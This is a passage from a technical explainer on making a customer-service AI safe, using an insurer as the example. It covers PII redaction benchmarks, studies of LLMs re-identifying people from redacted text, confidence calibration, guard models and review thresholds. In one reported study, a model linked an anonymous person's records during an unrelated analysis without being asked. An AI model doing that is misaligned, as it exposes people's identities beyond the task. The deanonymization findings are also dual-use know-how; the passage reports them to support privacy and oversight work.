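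Its precision was only 0.250 and 0.271. SPY's narrow definition of personal data, which covers only the questioner's own details, matters more here. The model that Zaratiana and colleagues built for their company, Fastino Labs, came first in the comparison, with an F1 of 0.475 and 0.467. Even these scores are low, which suggests that the task as SPY defines it is hard for any detector that ignores whose data it is removing.

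Redaction performance also depends on the type of text. In the evaluation on 32 benchmarks, Privacy Filter's F1 was 0.86 on synthetic data from the same publisher as its developer's main benchmark, but 0.60 on customer-support text. The customer-support score is the better guide for the insurer.

Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *REDACTIONBENCH*, tried to build a test that doesn't depend on one vendor's list of categories. They marked up 200 documents, most of which started from real sources such as government forms. The median document has 108 marked items, compared with between three and seven in the popular synthetic datasets. Some items are mandatory, such as a password, and a redactor must always remove them. Others are contextual, which means that reasonable people could either remove them or leave them. The score is

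R-Score = coverage of mandatory items / (number of mandatory items + penalties for partly removed contextual items + penalties for false alarms)

Suppose a document has four mandatory items. A redactor removes three of them and misses the fourth, removes half of a contextual item such as a job title, and also deletes a harmless word. Its score is 3 / (4 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.55. If it had left the job title and the harmless word alone, it would have scored 0.75. Removing the whole job title would not have lowered the score either.

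Privacy Filter scored 0.58. Both missed items and false alarms lower this score, so it isn't the share of items found. Frontier language models that edited the documents with tools averaged 0.71. On a subset of 48 documents, these models averaged 0.81, while the majority decisions of 85 human participants scored 0.77. Large models may therefore be better redactors than small detectors, but an insurer would have to show them the unredacted text.

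### Recognising someone without a name

Even if the system detected every name, address and number, it would not fully protect the neighbour, because the customer would still know who "the person upstairs whose washing machine leaked on Sunday" is.

Walia and colleagues measured this kind of leftover information for race. A language model rated the racial clues in 1,445 police reports, and the researchers used the ratings to predict whether the arrested person was non-White, first with all the clues and then without those that redaction would remove. They scored the predictions by the probability that a random non-White case ranks above a random White case from the same county, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

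| Information available | Chance of ranking the pair correctly |
|---|---|
| The full narrative | 0.821 |
| Without what California's law removes | 0.702 |
| Also without locations, hair and eye colour | 0.627 |
| Only basic facts that a prosecutor always has | 0.529 |

A tool that redacted everything on the law's list would still leave a good deal of information about race, because the list omits locations. Fixing that requires changing the list, since better detection wouldn't help. The effect on prosecutors is less certain because the researchers tested only a statistical model.

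These clues can also reveal a person's name. Three studies from 2026 tested whether language models can combine them to identify people.

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links, but kept details such as employers and interests. A language model with web search then identified 226 of the users (67%) correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. These people had never tried to hide, and the researchers say they are much easier to identify than most anonymous users. The study supports the claim that it has become cheap to identify someone who has written a lot about their life, but the 67% rate can't be applied to the general public.

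The researchers also tested the model on 33 interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had redacted before publishing. They judge that the model identified 9 of the scientists, but they had to check the matches by hand because no answer key exists.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares GPT-5 with a classical matching method, using film ratings that Netflix released without names for a competition, the Netflix Prize. Given two of a person's ratings, with some errors added, GPT-5 picked the right record out of 1,000 in 79.2% of cases, compared with 56.0% for the classical method.

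That is the widest gap in the experiment. The classical method reached 60.2% when it allowed dates to differ by up to 21 days, which is the fairer setting because the researchers had shifted the dates by up to that much. Claude 4.5 reached only 53.3%, and its results varied widely between samples. With eight ratings, every method succeeded more than 97% of the time. The result shows that one model could work without a purpose-built method and outperform it when there were few clues. The experiment used tables of ratings, so it provides little evidence about prose.

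In another experiment, closer to an insurer's everyday use, Ko and colleagues gave models two small tables that had one person in common, one of them anonymous, and asked for an ordinary business analysis. Without being asked to, Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 did so in 0% to 25%. Adding a privacy instruction cut these rates to 7% and 0%, respectively, but made the analysis somewhat worse.

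Wen and Li (2026) tested redaction as a defence in *AGENTDOXX*. They generated interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew each person's identity, and chose 143 interviews from which at least one of 12 model set-ups had identified the person. The average set-up identified 75.1% of these people before redaction and 62.0% after Presidio had masked the named entities. At least one set-up still succeeded on 85.3% of the redacted interviews. These figures show how little Presidio helped once a person was identifiable, not how often redaction fails in general, because the sample excluded every interview on which all the set-ups had failed.

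Presidio changed only 0.42% of the characters. Ordinary phrasing, such as a role mentioned together with a project and a period of time, still revealed who people were. When Wen and Li removed passages that a model had learned to recognise as revealing, average accuracy fell to 35.1%, with 2.64% of the characters changed. Replacing true details with false ones had a similar effect, but an interview containing false facts may be useless to its readers.

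All three studies gave the models far more information than one chat reply contains. They are most relevant to the insurer's archive, where a customer's conversations over several years might mention a job, an illness and a street.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004 that privacy is a matter of contextual integrity, meaning that a flow of information respects privacy if it suits the setting where it occurs. Sharing the same fact can be harmless in one setting and a violation in another, depending on who receives it and why. Brynjólfsson and colleagues adopt this view and compare a phone number in a public directory with the same number in a medical record.

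The neighbour told the insurer about the leak so that it could deal with the damage. A claims handler may read her report for that purpose, but the assistant must not pass it on to the customer downstairs. The customer may already know her name, perhaps from the doorbell, but shouldn't learn from the insurer that she reported the leak. No detector has a label for that fact. But a detector will flag the customer's own account number even when the customer has logged in to check it.

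A fixed list of categories therefore removes some information the recipient should see and leaves in some they shouldn't, because it describes the data but not the recipient or the purpose. The insurer's software usually has this information, so it's possible to enforce a rule such as "no customer may see what another customer told us", though that takes more than a redactor.

The theory doesn't settle every case. In the study by Brynjólfsson and colleagues, people removed 89.4% of the mandatory items but only 47.7% of the contextual ones. Some participants removed nearly all the contextual items and others hardly any. One advantage of a list is that staff can read it, agree on it and test it. The benchmark also presents each document without the user's question or the conversation so far, so a high score would not prove that a system can judge whether a particular reader should see a particular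 fact.

### The case for redacting anyway

Most disclosures involve no attacker. A customer may come across a neighbour's name in a reply, or an engineer may see one in a log while fixing a fault. Even an imperfect redactor helps prevent these accidents. Privacy Filter removed every name from about a third of the police narratives, and this per-document count leaves out the names it removed from the rest. It also hid more than 95% of the identifiers in Beskorovainyi's documents, so a thief who obtained the redacted text couldn't use the details it had removed, such as card numbers.

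The right measure depends on what the insurer plans to do with the text. If it wants fewer personal details to reach its model provider or its own staff, the share of details removed is a reasonable measure, and the current tools are worth running. If it wants to publish its transcripts or share them with researchers, a single missed detail can expose a customer, and so can a description that contains no name. The insurer would then need to test redaction document by document on its own text and try to re-identify people from the redacted versions, and it might still decide not to release them.

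## What does a confidence score measure, and when is it right?

The insurer's filters and redactors produce scores as well as decisions, and software can also score the assistant's answer itself. Whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of being right depends on what the score measures and how the software calculates it.

Suppose a customer asks about the excess (the part of a claim the customer has to pay) and the assistant replies, "Your excess is £250." A confidence score for the *answer* estimates the chance that the excess is £250, while a score for the guard's *verdict* estimates the chance that the guard is right about whether the reply breaks a rule. If the true excess is £350, the answer is wrong, but a guard that checks for promises and other people's data is right to pass it. If the assistant truthfully writes "Anna Novak reported the leak", the guard should still stop the reply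 because it contains another person's data.

For a guard with a policy-alignment score, the confidence in its verdict is the larger of P(yes) and P(no). For the reply about claims "usually paid within ten days", P(yes) was 0.43, so the guard passed it with a confidence of 0.57. Scoring an answer is harder because its correctness depends on facts that may not be in the text.

### Scores from a single answer

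The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model computed while generating the answer. If "£250" takes three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the probability of the whole answer is their product, 0.432. Long answers would always score badly if software used the product, so it usually takes the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 0.432, or 0.76.

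A confidence score based on token probabilities reflects how predictable the wording is, which isn't quite the same as how likely the answer is to be true. "Two hundred and fifty pounds" means the same as "£250", but the more probability the model gives to one wording, the less is left for the other. Many providers also hide token probabilities. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, could use them for Llama 3 8B but not for GPT-5 mini or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

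Stated confidence works with any model because the software only has to ask for a number along with the answer. But models tend to state high numbers. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) gives a likely reason. The usual training for reasoning models rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer and penalises "I don't know" as much as an error. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) adds that the stated numbers cluster on the same few values whether the answer is right or wrong. If the assistant attaches "95%" to nearly everything, the insurer can't use the number to pick out doubtful replies.

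A third method, called P(True), shows the model its finished answer, asks whether it is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. If the provider hides token probabilities, the software can ask several times and count how often the model answers "True". Because the same model writes and checks the answer, it may well repeat its mistake.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Software can also ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. Suppose it asks about the excess ten times, and seven answers give £250, two give £350 and one gives £500. The simplest score for £250 is the share of answers that agree with it, which is 0.7.

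Semantic entropy uses the whole split. As Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, describe it, the software puts two samples in the same group if each implies the other, so "£250" and "two hundred and fifty pounds" count as one meaning. If pᵢ is the share of samples in group i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

For the ten samples, this gives

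H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80

The entropy is in nats because it uses the natural logarithm. It is 0 when all ten samples have the same meaning and ln 10, or 2.30, when all ten have different meanings. A split of 7, 1, 1 and 1 would have the same agreement of 0.7 but a higher entropy of 0.94, because the three samples outside the majority also differ in meaning from one another.

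Semantic entropy requires several generations for every question, plus comparisons between them, but it can identify wrong answers better than token probability does. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared scores on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions, with each score withholding the same share of answers. On average, 59% of the answers withheld using token probability were wrong, compared with 85% using semantic entropy.

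Both sampling methods rely on the assumption that a model able to answer a question correctly will keep giving the same answer. That assumption fails when a question has several correct answers. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, give the example of a request for a headache drug that needs no prescription. Of 20 samples, 12 name ibuprofen and 6 name acetaminophen, so acetaminophen scores only 0.3 even though 18 of the samples are correct. They built a set of 12,000 questions with one, two, four or six correct answers. The table shows the average scores for Llama 3.1 70B.

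| | One correct answer | Six correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were correct | 48.0% | 61.7% |
| Stated confidence | 94.8% | 92.3% |
| P(True) | 79.2% | 75.4% |
| Token probability | 77.6% | 71.0% |
| Agreement among samples | 51.3% | 35.9% |

The agreement score was close to the model's actual accuracy when a question had one right answer. When there were six, the model did better but its agreement score fell. The effect was weaker in the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because a smaller model has learned fewer of the right answers. One remedy the researchers tested is to add up the probabilities of the sampled answers, so that several likely answers all count towards the score. The insurer could expect this problem with a question such as "Which plumbers can I use?", but not with one about the excess.

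### Errors that the model repeats

The opposite failure, in which a wrong answer gets a good score, is more dangerous. If the search system fetches last year's contract, all ten samples may give an excess of £250 when the current figure is £350. The samples then form one group, so the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0, which is the best possible score.

In their March 2026 study, Phillips and colleagues found many such cases without any misleading document. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on general and medical questions. With Qwen3 4B, many questions had an entropy near zero, and the model answered some of these correctly and others incorrectly. An entropy threshold can't separate right answers from wrong ones when their entropy is the same.

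Researchers compared semantic entropy with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. They trained the probe on questions labelled by whether the model had answered correctly, and it could often tell right answers from wrong ones when entropy scored them the same. The table shows, for a set of trivia questions, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a random right one. Guessing would give 0.5.

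| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |

Neither method was better in every case, and their scores were only moderately correlated, so combining them makes sense. A combined score generally did better than entropy alone. The main exception was on the hardest medical questions, which the models often got wrong. There, adding the probe to semantic entropy brought no reliable gain. All the answers were short, so the results may not apply to longer ones, such as a three-paragraph explanation of a contract. They also may not apply to much larger models.

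Probes need labelled answers and access to the model's activations, which the insurer can't normally see in a model it rents. They also need retraining when the model changes, but updates can make the other scores less reliable too. When Zhang and colleagues trained their models to answer more accurately, accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points, but in Llama 3.1 8B the token probabilities, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A probe refitted to the new model held up better. An insurer whose provider releases a more accurate model should therefore test its confidence scores again before relying on the old thresholds.

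### Support in the source documents

All these methods use signs of uncertainty in the model. A groundedness score instead compares the answer with the retrieved documents. One way to compute it is to split the answer into claims and have a guard model check each against the documents. For example, a reply might be "Your contract covers burst pipes. The excess is £250. You have 60 days to claim." If the contract supports the first two claims but doesn't mention a deadline, the score is 2/3, and the software can identify the third sentence as the one to remove.

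This suits the insurer because most of its answers should come from a contract. It catches an invented deadline even if the model would invent the same one every time. It doesn't catch the excess from last year's contract, because that document supports the figure. It also doesn't flag the neighbour's name in "Anna Novak reported the leak", because the handler's note supports that statement.

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) argues for tracing every claim to a source file, which the paper calls a receipt. Sánchez, who works for Toryx, gave six leading models 41 questions about invented financial documents. All six were less accurate when they had to find the documents they needed among irrelevant ones than when they had only the documents they needed. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 67.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 82.9% to 78.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The paper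 also describes a real case in which Claude Fable 5 combined accurate figures with a made-up explanation. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows why a single score for the whole answer may hide the part that is wrong.

### Calibration and ranking

A score is calibrated if answers with a score of 0.8 turn out correct 80% of the time, and likewise for every other value. Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a set of scores is from this. The software sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of answers:

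ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. The table works this out for 100 invented answers.

| Answers in the bin | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 12 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.010 |

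The ECE is 0.075 + 0.015 + 0.010 = 0.10, so confidence differs from accuracy by ten percentage points on average. The result depends somewhat on how many bins the analyst chooses.

A low ECE doesn't make a score useful. In the example, 73 of the 100 answers are correct. If the software gave every answer a confidence of 0.73, the ECE would be zero, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, but nobody could use the score to find the 27 wrong answers. Finding them requires a score that ranks the answers, with wrong ones lower than right ones. A score can also rank answers perfectly and still be poorly calibrated, as it would be if every right answer scored 0.52 and every wrong one 0.51.

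The insurer needs good ranking to send the most doubtful replies to staff, and calibration to treat 0.95 as meaning one error in twenty. The Brier score, another common measure, reflects both. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome. For an answer given with a confidence of 0.9, the squared difference is 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong.

### Calibration of frontier models

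ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and recorded their stated confidence. Someone who guessed among the four options and always stated 25% would get a Brier score of about 0.19. Five of the models did worse than that, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question. The paper makes much of the fact that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated, but a tie to three decimal places is thin support for that. The five models that did worse than a cautious guesser are better evidence that ability and calibration can diverge.

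Newer models have been well calibrated on some tasks. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested stated confidence on 15 text-labelling tasks and found a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.066 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1. Both were better calibrated than Jev, a specialised model that returns probabilities directly, which scored 0.157. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most of the models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 points, but the leading models a month later were close to calibrated.

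The result was very different in research mathematics. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. Its average estimate of its chance was 61.7%, but it settled only 10.3% of them. The table compares this result with the portrait study and a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran.

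| Task | Model | Average stated confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-made portraits | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.1 points |
| Spotting AI-made portraits | Claude Fable 5 | −5.7 points |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.8 points |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | −7.8 points |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +13.5 points |
| Settling open conjectures | ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | +51.4 points |

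Selecting only problems with high estimates exaggerates the last figure, because it tends to pick those whose estimates are too high. Even so, versions of the same model were almost exactly right about portraits and very wrong about conjectures. Calling a model well calibrated makes little sense without naming the task, and nobody has published a figure for questions about insurance contracts. The insurer would have to compute the ECE itself, by having staff check the model's answers to a few hundred of its own questions.

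The prompt also affects calibration. Zong and colleagues told GPT-5 mini how many points it would gain or lose for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", and added a short list of principles about honesty and evidence. Its ECE on factual questions fell from 0.172 to 0.104. This improvement required only a change to the prompt, but the method was no better than a plain threshold on stated confidence at choosing which questions to decline.

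### Confidence in a guard's verdict

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026) gives the broadest comparison for verdicts. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign, and asked each model whether to flag them. The main test covers four specialised guards and six open general-purpose models, most of which are old, dating from 2024. The confidence scores in the table come from token probabilities.

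| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 0.125 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 0.169 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 0.194 | 0.051 |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 0.198 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 0.125 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 0.368 | 0.118 |

Llama flagged 85% of the benign items, and OLMo missed 54% of the harmful ones. OLMo was also tied for the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) in the table before scaling, so an insurer that chose a guard by calibration alone could choose the one that misses the most harmful items.

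Some of these error rates depend on trivial details of the prompt. The models answered (A) to flag and (B) to pass. When Hu swapped the letters on a benchmark of moral judgments, the share of bad actions that OLMo missed fell from 80% to 2%, and its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. The insurer can run the same check on its own guard in an afternoon.

Temperature scaling, the correction behind the last column, divides the logits by a constant T before the software turns them into probabilities. If the logit for "flag" is 6 higher than the other logit, the guard's confidence is 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶), or 0.998. With T = 6, the difference shrinks to 1 and the confidence to 0.73. Hu chose the T that best fitted one half of the items and measured the ECE on the other half. The best values ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, so every model had been overconfident. Scaling cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.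 It can't change a verdict, because the larger logit stays larger, and it doesn't change the order of the items.

Half the items in this test are harmful, so the scaled scores, like the flags in the test of PLLuM's Guard, look more reliable than they would be in ordinary traffic. In the test, a score of 0.9 for "harmful" means odds of nine to one that the item is harmful. If one reply in a hundred is forbidden, the odds become 9 × 1/99, a chance of about 8%. The insurer should fit T on its own traffic, or correct for the difference in the share of harmful items.

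Human review catches more errors when the confidence score ranks wrong verdicts below correct ones. Hu withheld the least confident half of the verdicts, as if people were going to review them, and measured the error rate in the half that stayed automatic. The rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 17.3% to 8.4% for Gemma. It fell only from 32.2% to 24.7% for OLMo, which was confident in many of its wrong verdicts. Few companies could have people review half of all verdicts, but they could use the same ranking to select a smaller share.

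Hu also found that, for all six models, stated confidence on a scale of 1 to 10 was better calibrated than token probability, but token probability was better at ranking the errors. A fitted temperature can repair calibration but not ranking, so token probability is the better choice where the insurer can get it.

The four specialised guards had lower calibration errors than the average general-purpose model and fewer false alarms (4% to 19%, compared with 33%). But two of them missed many of the harmful items, with Llama Guard 3 missing 34.5% and ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, missing 50.2%.

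### Guards whose scores bunch at zero and one

Confidence is difficult to score when a guard writes out its reasoning before its verdict. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined one such guard, which judges text and images, and found that 99.8% of its scores were at zero or one. The likely explanation is that the verdict only repeats the conclusion the reasoning has already reached, so its probability reflects that reasoning rather than the difficulty of the case.

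This leaves the operator almost no way to adjust the guard, because moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changes few verdicts if few scores lie in between. When Na required a false alarm rate of at most 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. Sampling several chains of reasoning and counting their verdicts would probably not help much, since new chains changed only 2.5% of the verdicts on text.

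Na's guard, ResponseGuard, gives a score in one pass without generating text. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling. Its error rate fell from 17.2% to 5.5% when the least confident half of its verdicts were set aside. Na compared it with only one family of reasoning guards, so the finding may not hold for others. But an insurer that wants written explanations could take its score from a direct verdict and ask for the reasoning afterwards, only when a person will read it.

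*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which is built on a model that fills in hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. The guard hides some of the reply's tokens and measures how well it can restore them given the label "unsafe", then does the same with the label "safe". The score, s, is the log-likelihood under "unsafe" minus the log-likelihood under "safe", and the probability that the text is unsafe is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). If the log-likelihoods are −5 and −7, s is 2 and the probability is 0.88. Every hidden token contributes to the score, so one alarming phrase should be less likely to push it to an extreme.

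LLaDA-Guard was better calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.0875 against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard. Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking, scoring 94.1 against 92.7 on a measure that covers all thresholds. The better choice depends on what the operator can fix. If Qwen3Guard responds to temperature scaling as Hu's models did, most of LLaDA-Guard's advantage in calibration might disappear, but Qwen3Guard would keep its lead in ranking.

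### Scoring a reply that isn't finished

Like the whole-reply version of Qwen3Guard, ResponseGuard often raises false alarms on unfinished text. When Na ran it after each sentence with a threshold of 0.5, it interrupted 28.5% of the harmless answers. ProbGuard (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), like StreamGuard, learns to predict the average outcome of 16 continuations, and can do so after about ten tokens. It also changes the guard's input from only the tokens the model chose to the 50 most likely tokens at each step, with their probabilities. If the model wrote "may" but "will" was almost as likely, the guard can take that into account.

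ProbGuard's Brier score was 79.6% lower than that of the best rival, and its ECE 71.9% lower, averaged over three models and three datasets. According to the abstract, ProbGuard was the best calibrated in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but in one of them a rival called ShieldHead had a slightly lower ECE (0.0942 against 0.0989). The comparison also favours ProbGuard because the researchers measured every guard against targets made in the same way as ProbGuard's training data, with the same judge model. Most of the rivals were trained to label text as safe or unsafe and weren't trained on such targets. In a separate test against six kinds of attack, at most 1% succeeded, but the test contained only harmful requests, so it didn't measure how many harmless replies the guard would cut off.

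Huang and colleagues also trained a version that received only the chosen tokens. On one dataset with Qwen3-8B, its Brier score was 0.0159, compared with 0.0141 for the full version and 0.1151 for Qwen3Guard-Stream. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from training on average outcomes, so an insurer whose provider hides the token probabilities might still benefit from the method.

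## How does a score become a decision to release, withhold or ask a person?

Suppose a million replies pass through the insurer's filter, and 1,000 of them (0.1%) break a rule. The filter catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. Few of the guards described so far are that accurate. Even so, this filter flags 950 violations and 9,990 harmless replies, so only about 9% of its flags are right.

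If r is the share of replies that break a rule, c the share of violations caught and f the false alarm rate, then

share of flags that are right = rc / (rc + (1 − r)f)

Catching all 1,000 violations would raise this share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Reducing false alarms does far more.

| False alarm rate | Violations flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
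| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

Real detectors show the same effect. *HALLMARK* (2026) tests how well language models spot bad entries in reference lists. If 2% of entries are bad, about 24 of every 25 that GPT-5.1 flags are fine. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector that ranks an attack above a harmless case 88% of the time, yet raises 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks. The share of correct alerts fell from 11.7% when the harmless cases were ordinary to 3.9% when they were all difficult. The insurer's traffic contains many difficult harmless cases, because every explanation of what a contract covers looks a little like a promise.

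One remedy is to run the filter only where violations are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends doing this with fraud checks by limiting them to high-value decisions. If all 1,000 promises occur in the 100,000 replies about claims, the insurer can skip the other 900,000 replies, and about 49% of the flags will be correct.

### Setting the threshold from costs

A filter can be worthwhile even if 91% of its flags are wrong. Say a false alarm costs the insurer £10, because the customer phones instead, and a miss costs £490 on average in complaints and goodwill payments. Without a filter, the 1,000 violations cost £490,000. With it, the 50 misses cost £24,500 and the false alarms £99,900, for a total of £124,400.

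The same costs determine the threshold. If a reply has probability p of breaking the rule, releasing it costs p × £490 on average, and withholding it costs (1 − p) × £10. Withholding is cheaper when

p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

which here is 10 / 500, or 0.02. The common default of 0.5 is right only when both errors cost the same. The insurer may also want a different threshold for each rule. If revealing a neighbour's name cost £9,990, the threshold for that rule would be 0.001.

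This calculation works only if the score is a calibrated probability for the insurer's own traffic. An engineer might have calibrated the guard on a test set in which half the items were forbidden, when only one in 1,000 real replies is. The insurer would then have to set the threshold at 0.95 to withhold replies that have a 2% or higher true probability of being forbidden.

Checking calibration at such low probabilities takes a lot of labelled data. Among 500 replies that each have a 2% chance of being a violation, staff should expect about ten violations, but chance could easily make it six or fourteen. An insurer without that much data can try several thresholds on the labelled replies it has and keep the one with the lowest total cost.

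### Sending doubtful replies to a person

A member of staff can settle doubtful cases. If a review costs £4 and the reviewer is always right, review is cheaper than release when p × £490 exceeds £4, or when p is above 0.8%. It is cheaper than withholding when (1 − p) × £10 exceeds £4, or when p is below 60%. The system should therefore release replies below 0.8%, withhold those above 60%, and send the rest to a person.

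Reviewers make mistakes, which narrows the band. If the reviewer misses one violation in five, a review costs £4 plus p × £98, and the band runs only from 1.0% to 5.6%. Above 5.6%, withholding the reply and accepting the telephone call is cheaper than risking that the reviewer approves a promise.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, applied costs like these to content moderation, where a language model labels posts and people check some of the labels. In one test, GPT-4o mini got 150 of about 900 labels wrong. They report that it would cost $127 to have no labels checked, $132 to use the best single confidence score to choose which labels people check, and $38 to use a combination of several scores.

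The $38 is too low because the cost formula counts the benefit of a caught error twice, first by leaving the error's cost out of the total and then by subtracting it. When the benefit is counted once, the combined score costs close to the $127 of asking nobody, and the single score costs more than $200. Such a small saving is to be expected, because the researchers set the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an error, so a review pays only when the label is more likely than not to be wrong. The combined score is still clearly better than the single score at choosing what to escalate, since it cut the number of reviews from 331 to 148.

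Staff time also limits how many outputs can be sent to a person. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) expresses this limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs to review, L the time a proper review takes and C the reviewers' total time. At three minutes each, the 10,940 flags in the opening example would take 547 hours to review. Two reviewers with 120 hours each could review 4,800 of the flags properly, or spend 79 seconds on each of the 10,940.

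Hurrying is probably the worse choice. *Flow-by-Flow* cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, which are less valid on average. A hurried reviewer at the insurer might likewise approve more promises. It would be safer to review the 4,800 cases where a person is most useful and let the cost threshold decide the rest.

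Reviewing a less risky case is sometimes more useful than reviewing the riskiest one. A reply with a 95% chance of breaking the rule hardly needs a person, because the system can withhold it. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking cases by the chance of an error, whether a reviewer could fix it, how much harm it would do and the resources the review would take. In the paper's own test, when reviewers could check 20% of answers, this ranking performed about the same as ranking by risk alone on one measure of exposure to wrong answers. It did better on another measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which kinds of error a reviewer can fix.

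### Conformal risk control

The insurer may want to promise a maximum error rate instead of minimising cost. This is a form of selective prediction, in which a system answers only when its score is good enough. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose the threshold so that the promise holds even if the scores are not calibrated.

Suppose the insurer wants at most a 2% chance that the next answer will be both wrong and released. Staff first label 999 past answers as right or wrong, and the software gives each one a confidence score. For each possible threshold, the software counts the wrong answers that it would release. It then picks the lowest threshold at which

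(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where k is that count, n is the number of labelled answers and α is the target. With n = 999 and α = 0.02, k can be at most 19.

The extra 1 counts the next answer in advance as a released error. The proof assumes that the next answer belongs to a group of 1,000, any of which was equally likely to come last. If at most 20 of them are released errors, the chance that the last one is a released error is at most 2%. Once the threshold is set, new answers don't need to be labeled. In *Taming Variability*, Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a threshold like this to decide whether to send an answer, abstain, regenerate or escalate.

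The guarantee has three limits. It assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled answers and the new ones were equally likely to arrive in any order. It holds on average over all the samples that staff might have labelled, so an unlucky sample can produce a threshold that is too low. Finally, it limits released errors as a share of all answers, including those not released. If the system releases only 40% of answers, released errors that make up 2% of all answers make up 5% of the answers customers see.

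Controlling the error rate among released answers is harder, because a stricter threshold can raise it. If the system releases ten answers and one is wrong, the rate is 10%. If a higher threshold then removes five correct answers, the rate rises to 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can fail badly when the error doesn't fall steadily as the threshold rises. *LEC* (2025) offers a way to control the rate among released answers. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows that LEC's rule for choosing the threshold can miss the target because the rate doesn't always fall as the threshold rises, and adds a correction.

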